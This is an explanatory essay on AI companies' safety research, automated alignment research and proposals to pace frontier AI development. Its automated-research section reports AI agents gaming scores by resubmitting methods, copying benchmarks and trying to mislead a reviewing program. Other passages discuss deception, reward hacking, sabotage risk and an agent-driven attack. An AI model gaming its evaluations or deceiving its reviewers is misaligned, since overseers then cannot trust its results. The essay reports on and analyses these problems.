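OpenAI announced that team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The team, led by Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to 20%. The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budget meetings.

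One of the sources said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On that last reading, OpenAI could have refused nearly every request in 2023 and 2024 without breaking its promise. The promise also covered only computing power secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more. If OpenAI had ten times as much by the fourth year, 5% of the old amount would be 0.5% of the new one.

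The pledge also covered more than one team. OpenAI dedicated the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that work elsewhere in the company counted. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, and his sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. A pledge that outsiders could check would have set a quarterly minimum, listed the teams that counted and required OpenAI to publish the result.

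Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account of the shortage and said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Office politics may therefore explain why some of the team's requests for compute were refused, and neither Leike nor these sources linked a refusal to a particular launch.

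Goldman (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the case for this but thought critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work alongside the people training the models may get their methods into products sooner, but they may also find it harder to protect a project that has no use in the next model.

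More researchers left that year. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had quit because he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". In August, Fortune (2024) named eight others who had gone, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner and the co-founder John Schulman. The list doesn't include each person's reasons for leaving, but a company that loses this many specialists benefits less from its computing power.

Some of the researchers who left OpenAI made choices that support part of the case for products. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reports that Leike had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for his research. He and Kirchner went on to do alignment research at Anthropic, which also sells models. Sutskever instead founded a company with no product to sell.

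In December 2023, the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. The research continued in 2026, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike and Kirchner, had AI agents work on the closely related problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports that the agents outperformed human researchers.

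### Counting safety papers

Published papers are one measure of how much research a company does. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classified 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as safety and reliability research. Under a narrower definition of safety research, limited to preventing large-scale misuse and accidents, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 80 papers between January 2022 and July 2024.

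Comparisons between companies depend just as much on the method. In one collection of about 2,300 safety papers, Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, but Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107. None of these counts adjusts for company size or a paper's importance, and they leave out any valuable work that a company keeps secret.

The topics are better evidence of drift than the totals. Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while attention to problems in deployed models, such as bias, had declined. They attribute this to commercial pressures and concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

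Companies with hundreds of millions of users should be unusually good at studying problems in real use, yet their published research has moved away from those problems and toward alignment and testing. Critics can't conclude from this shift alone that companies have abandoned the long term, because concern about existential risk was part of the reason for it. But companies also need alignment and testing to launch their next models, so a paper's topic doesn't show whether the work serves long-term safety or the next release.

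### Anthropic's staff transfers

Anthropic's recent transfers are evidence that a company can move people into safety work as well as out of it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by November 2026 the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams (inference means running a trained model). Constantin reported that more than 100 others began moving that month.

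One hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but probably a much larger share of the engineers who can train a frontier model. A company without products would have had fewer such engineers to transfer. These engineers know how training works in practice, which should help them find faults in it.

Critics can reasonably answer that Anthropic needed so many transfers because its safety work had fallen behind its capabilities. Much of the new work is also for current or imminent models. Better misuse classifiers would let Anthropic release models it is holding back, and fixing security flaws protects the company as well as the public. Some of the work is longer-term. Mathur reports that Anthropic is assessing major advances in its algorithms before using them in training, to check whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models.

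To judge the effect on long-term research, we would need to know how many people went to each project and how long they stayed. An engineer who spends six weeks on security before returning to pretraining has helped make one model safer, but an engineer who moves permanently to alignment could affect many models.

### Automated alignment research

A shortage of researchers would matter less if AI could do some of the work. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten faults that already have public benchmarks:

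| Failure | Behaviour they tried to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandoning the truth to agree with a user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Making a statement under pressure that contradicts what the model knows |
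| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information inappropriately |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing the answer |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model. The agents shared their results and built on one another's methods.

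For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(trained score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If training raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, the method closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to improve the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. Because the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n numbers, a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

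For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every comparison they reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations of up to five turns.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

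The comparison favours the agents because they could see their scores and try again, while the people could not. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck inflated it. If random error in a score had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 5 points better than it was. An error of that size couldn't explain the gap on deception, but the chance to learn from 150 attempts might explain much of it. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine them.

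A later experiment came closer to the case that matters for long-term safety, where a weaker model has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for a slightly more capable model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained checkpoint scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples, but it had been working to raise the checkpoint's score on the same kind of audit, so the trained checkpoint may do less well on other measures.

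### What the agents could not settle

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also confirmed the suspected cases. It could have missed tricks that it does not classify as cheating, so the true rate may be higher.

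Chen and colleagues state several other limits. They tested only failures measurable by benchmarks or automated audits, which are imperfect guides to real use. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies train many of their agents. The methods could have damaged abilities nobody tested. Researchers at leading companies might also have produced better ideas than the 28 participants.

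*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* had an earlier title that included the word "reliably". The new title fits the evidence better, because an agent can improve a score only if someone has already recognised the problem and built a test for it.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why the remaining problems may be much harder. Important parts of alignment research have no clear measure of success, and people can't easily check the work. Even if no agent tried to sabotage the research, agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and a company could become confident in a model that is still misaligned.

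The same agents can also speed up capability research. According to WPXI, METR's researchers believed that AI assistance was much of the reason Anthropic was developing its models faster. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could progress more slowly than capability because some dangerous failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. A team can try hundreds of 30-minute fixes in the time it takes to observe a few such failures.

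### Three questions for a research project

A general argument about products can't settle whether a particular project helps long-term safety. It is more useful to ask:

- Would the project have happened without the product?
- Does the result hold for stronger models?
- Does the company publish the result even when it is embarrassing?

The automated research study's agents ran on a commercial model, so the study depended on a product. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the processors that trained the small models. A university could have paid for that, although only Anthropic could provide an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. The project depended much more on having one very capable model than on frequent launches.

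The evidence about stronger models is encouraging but limited. In most cases, agents improved models far weaker than themselves. Sonnet 5 trained a model stronger than itself, but only slightly, whereas people may one day have to supervise a system far more capable than they are.

The study reported its cheating rate and weaknesses, and its code is public. But the main result flattered Anthropic, so publishing it was not a hard test of the company's openness. The most awkward finding was that training on a few thousand examples nearly matched Anthropic's full alignment training on one audit.

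OpenAI's research on simulated deployment, by contrast, could not have been done in the same form without the product, because it replayed real ChatGPT conversations. It also needed several releases to compare its forecasts with what happened later, so fast product work helped directly. But those releases were closely related models, so the result may not hold for much stronger ones. OpenAI did publish an embarrassing error, its large underestimate of calculator hacking.

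Outsiders can't tell how many worse results a company has kept to itself. thezvi notes that risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally Google, often include findings that embarrass the companies, which is a good sign but doesn't show what the reports left out. A company could provide better evidence by publicly describing its main safety projects before it has the results, as the automated study's rule requires. If a project then disappeared, outsiders would at least know to ask about it.

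## Rivals, pace and proposals for common rules

A company can believe that six more weeks of tests would make its model safer and still decide against them. The usual reason, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, is that each week of waiting gives a rival time to release something better and win over the company's customers, investors and researchers. If every company waited, none would lose ground to the others, but none wants to go first. OpenAI and Anthropic both address this worry in their safety policies, with clauses that let them relax a requirement if a rival doesn't follow it.

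### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a simple game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

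A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two companies have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. If one company then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.01. It wins about half the time, and winning now carries a 1% risk of disaster, so its expected loss is only 0.005. The company therefore gains by lowering its safety, and its rival has the same incentive.

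As both companies keep cutting, winning becomes less valuable because it is more likely to end in disaster. At *s* = 0.5, another cut of 0.01 gains 0.005 and costs 0.005, so both stop. Neither can then do better by changing its own choice, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium. For *n* teams that know nobody's capability, the equilibrium is

*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*.

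In the example, the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 50%, and each company's chance of building a successful AI has fallen from 50% to 25%. Both companies would have preferred to stay completely safe.

Applying the formulas from the paper to a few other cases gives these risks of disaster:

| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
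|---|---|---|---|
| Two hostile teams (*e* = 1, *µ* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two less hostile teams (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five hostile teams (*e* = 1, *µ* = 1) | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two hostile teams, with a wider range of capability (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams always reduces the risk. So does a wider range of capability, because cutting safety is then less likely to change who wins. More teams usually increase the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

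Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader then moves only as fast as it must to stay ahead of the second team, and with *e* = 1, its safety level equals its lead. A leader that is 0.5 ahead runs a 50% risk of disaster, and one that is only 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk. Companies that publish their capabilities could therefore make a close race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement.

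The model helps explain how companies that all dislike a risk can still end up taking it, but its percentages are not forecasts. It has one race with one winner, whereas AI companies release systems repeatedly and the second-placed company can still earn billions. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, but a real company can cause one with an AI system that it never releases.

### Changing what companies gain from haste

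In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that companies can escape such a race because liability, reputation and shared standards change their incentives.

We can add liability to the two-company example. Suppose a company that causes a disaster also has to pay a penalty *L*, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. The equilibrium becomes

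*s* = 1/2 + *L* / (1 + *L*)

for penalties up to 1. A penalty of 0.5 raises safety to 0.83 and reduces the risk of disaster from 50% to 17%. A penalty of 1 makes complete safety the best choice for both companies. Losing customers after an accident would have the same effect as a fine of the same size.

Liability works only if the company pays damages, which is unlikely after the worst disasters. In a passage thezvi quotes, Amodei says he wants to keep existing liability and add regulation. He does not think complying with an AI law should protect a company from being sued.

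If a shared standard held both companies to complete safety, neither would fall behind by being careful, and each company's chance of success would rise from 25% back to 50%. Companies could therefore want a rule that binds them, provided it also binds their rivals.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

The case for common rules became more urgent in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October, using data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

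METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch AI's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. After also considering other evidence, METR estimated that the current pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

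METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it considered this number very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People still led the research and used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, since employees gave them with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

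METR's estimate depends partly on newer, unreleased models that outsiders can't test. Including them made it higher than the earlier estimate of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thought someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

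METR listed other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. The estimate could also be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

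If METR's estimate is roughly right, a safety method that takes a year to develop will have to work on models that would have been two years away at the old pace. The estimate covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up as much.

### From a staff letter to a proposed law

The idea of limiting the pace of AI predates the current alarm. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that leading developers could agree to limit annual growth in frontier capability, with a new international organisation to back the agreement.

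In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter to ask the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, interpreted the letter as resting on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down would help. They found good evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but were less sure how much it would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They concluded that the government should prepare now.

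Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for the industry to slow down. He defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators confirming that companies had done so. He called for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

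He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or dangerous agents. Researchers can learn more from current models, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, so his plan included an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

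In his November essay, Amodei turned to legislation. He had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His outline for a federal law now had five principles, which Asianet Newsable and NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) describe:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents to the public.
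2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and authorities can block a release.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models.
5. Authorities can stop the training or use of models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

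Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough. He compared AI with aviation and medicine, where one careless company can endanger the public even if the others are careful. He also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

thezvi supported the first three principles but doubted that they had enough force. The major companies already test their models, and one that wanted to mislead the government could write a risk report that met the formal requirements and revealed little. The power to block a model is stronger, but how strong depends on who sets the thresholds and how much evidence an agency needs before it can act.

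### What a waiting period would do

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then build still better ones. In its full form, a model would design and train its successor without people. Amodei thinks models may be able to do this soon, though not today. He compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

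Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, and he said that Anthropic might lengthen its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A longer voluntary wait would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage to rivals that don't wait, whereas a law would apply to all of them.

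A fixed wait before a company may use each new model slows fast development much more than slow development. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each generation and can't start until it is allowed to use the previous one. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8%. If a model could instead build its successor in 10 days, there could be 36 generations in a year with no wait, 15 with a 14-day wait, 5 with a 60-day wait, and 3 with a 90-day wait.

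Anthropic's present pace lies between these cases. It finished training three of its unreleased models between July and October 2026, or roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, a 14-day wait would keep researchers from using the newest model for about a third of the time before the next was ready. Under a 60-day wait, the next model would be ready before researchers could use the last one, so they would always work with an older model. They could still make progress with it, so the wait would slow development by less than its full length.

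The rule would also need careful definitions. A company might avoid a wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones. It might also describe capability research as safety research, which Amodei's plan exempts, and some work is both. Because the wait restricts research, not sales, it would not by itself give anyone more time to test a model before release.

### Can anyone measure the frontier?

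OpenAI proposes requiring developers to prove their safeguards before passing shared capability thresholds, a plan that depends even more on measurement. It would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments, so a lower number is better.

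The first threshold would be whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, because OpenAI has found this harder as models become more capable. OpenAI also published its progress in perplexity, although this could help competitors. It cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

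Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that developers already calculate, but it depends on a company's test text and on how its software divides that text into fragments. According to Infocom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the improvement models get from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because the company calculated them on its own internal code. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the thresholds.

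Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred the idea of pacing to a pause. The New Indian Express made a similar point about arms control. In the SALT agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles, which each side could count by satellite, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

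METR's work suggests that inside access helps but doesn't solve the problem. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's own data, METR could only estimate that the acceleration was between 1.3 and 3 times. If a law had limited the acceleration to 1.5 times, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had broken it. A waiting period is easier to check, because an embedded evaluator could see from a company's records when training finished and which model its researchers used afterwards.

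### The White House Accord

The United States already has one voluntary common agreement on AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it.

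In the race model, an unenforceable promise changes the payoffs only through reputation, though that can still matter. OpenAI linked its embedded assessments to the Accord, and a company that refused to appoint an auditor would have to explain itself to journalists and investors. But the Accord does little to reassure a company that if it waits, its rivals will too.

Events since September give that company good reason to doubt it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's first essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing frontier models that autumn. None of these releases breaks a promise, because the companies had agreed to pace their work, not to stop it. But they had not agreed on a speed, so it is hard to say what would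 break the agreement.

### Who would write the rules

The companies asking for regulation are among those best able to afford to comply with it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that rules written around companies with large legal teams would let those companies shape the rules and keep others out. The economist George Stigler argued more generally, decades ago, that industries usually acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit.

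Amodei's principles apply to frontier developers, so most start-ups would be exempt. The exemption helps product companies such as Elicit, but it helps less if a new company wants to train a frontier model, because mandatory tests and evaluators would take a larger share of its budget than of Anthropic's. This objection applies less to the waiting period, because it mostly restricts whoever is ahead.

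Some of the companies' drafts give critics better evidence than their essays do. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would have overridden much state law and was not clearly better than passing nothing. One critic, Nathan Calvin, thought the bill would also make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Overriding state law fits poorly with Amodei's later position that states should be free to go further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The framework specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it specified the thresholds, the measurements or the organisations that would assess companies.

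Le Pogam also objected that Amodei's long discussion of controlling AI never addressed how to control the officials who could shut it down. A regulator can block a safe model, approve a dangerous one, or use its power for political ends. A rule aimed at some users can also affect all of them, as when an order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone in June.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh this risk. They would start with measures that are useful even if the danger proves exaggerated, such as more transparency about automated research and better technical expertise in government. If AI research later passed a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and wider use of existing models. This approach does less harm if regulators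 are wrong, but it leaves less time to build a stronger system if the danger arrives quickly.

### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation of models by the full 90 days, two generations would use up a six-month lead. The real delay would probably be shorter, since research could continue with older models, but a company or government can't be sure of that in advance.

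Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers too, by restricting exports of advanced chips and protecting American models from theft. This makes cooperation harder. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

The New Indian Express describes a newer two-player race model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that helps explain why an agreement is difficult. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the other player catches up. According to the newspaper, this outcome ends if the trailing player comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack could do more to bring about an agreement than export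 controls. Export controls could still preserve the lead that gives the leader room to slow down in the meantime.

*Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), a column in Observer, proposes to avoid this problem by slowing only releases. Companies would develop models as fast as they liked but test them before sale, as drug companies do. The United States could then keep its technical lead while customers got better-tested products. But the proposal would not prevent damage before release, such as the Hugging Face attack.

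### Trump, Zuckerberg and Congress

Trump rejected Amodei's call within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax", asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the race model, this attitude creates the most danger, because a team that sees no value in second place has the most reason to cut safety. But a government might well see a technology with military uses this way, and the model does not show that Trump is wrong about how much winning matters.

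Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example shows that a company can wait without a common rule, but it doesn't show that a company will wait as long as the tests require, or wait at all when a delay would mean losing the lead.

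Other politicians think Amodei asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna wants a ban on self-improving AI, with civil and criminal liability for companies whose models break the law. A ban would avoid having to choose a safe speed, but determining which models it covered would require the same measurements.

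Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law, but Trump could veto it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.
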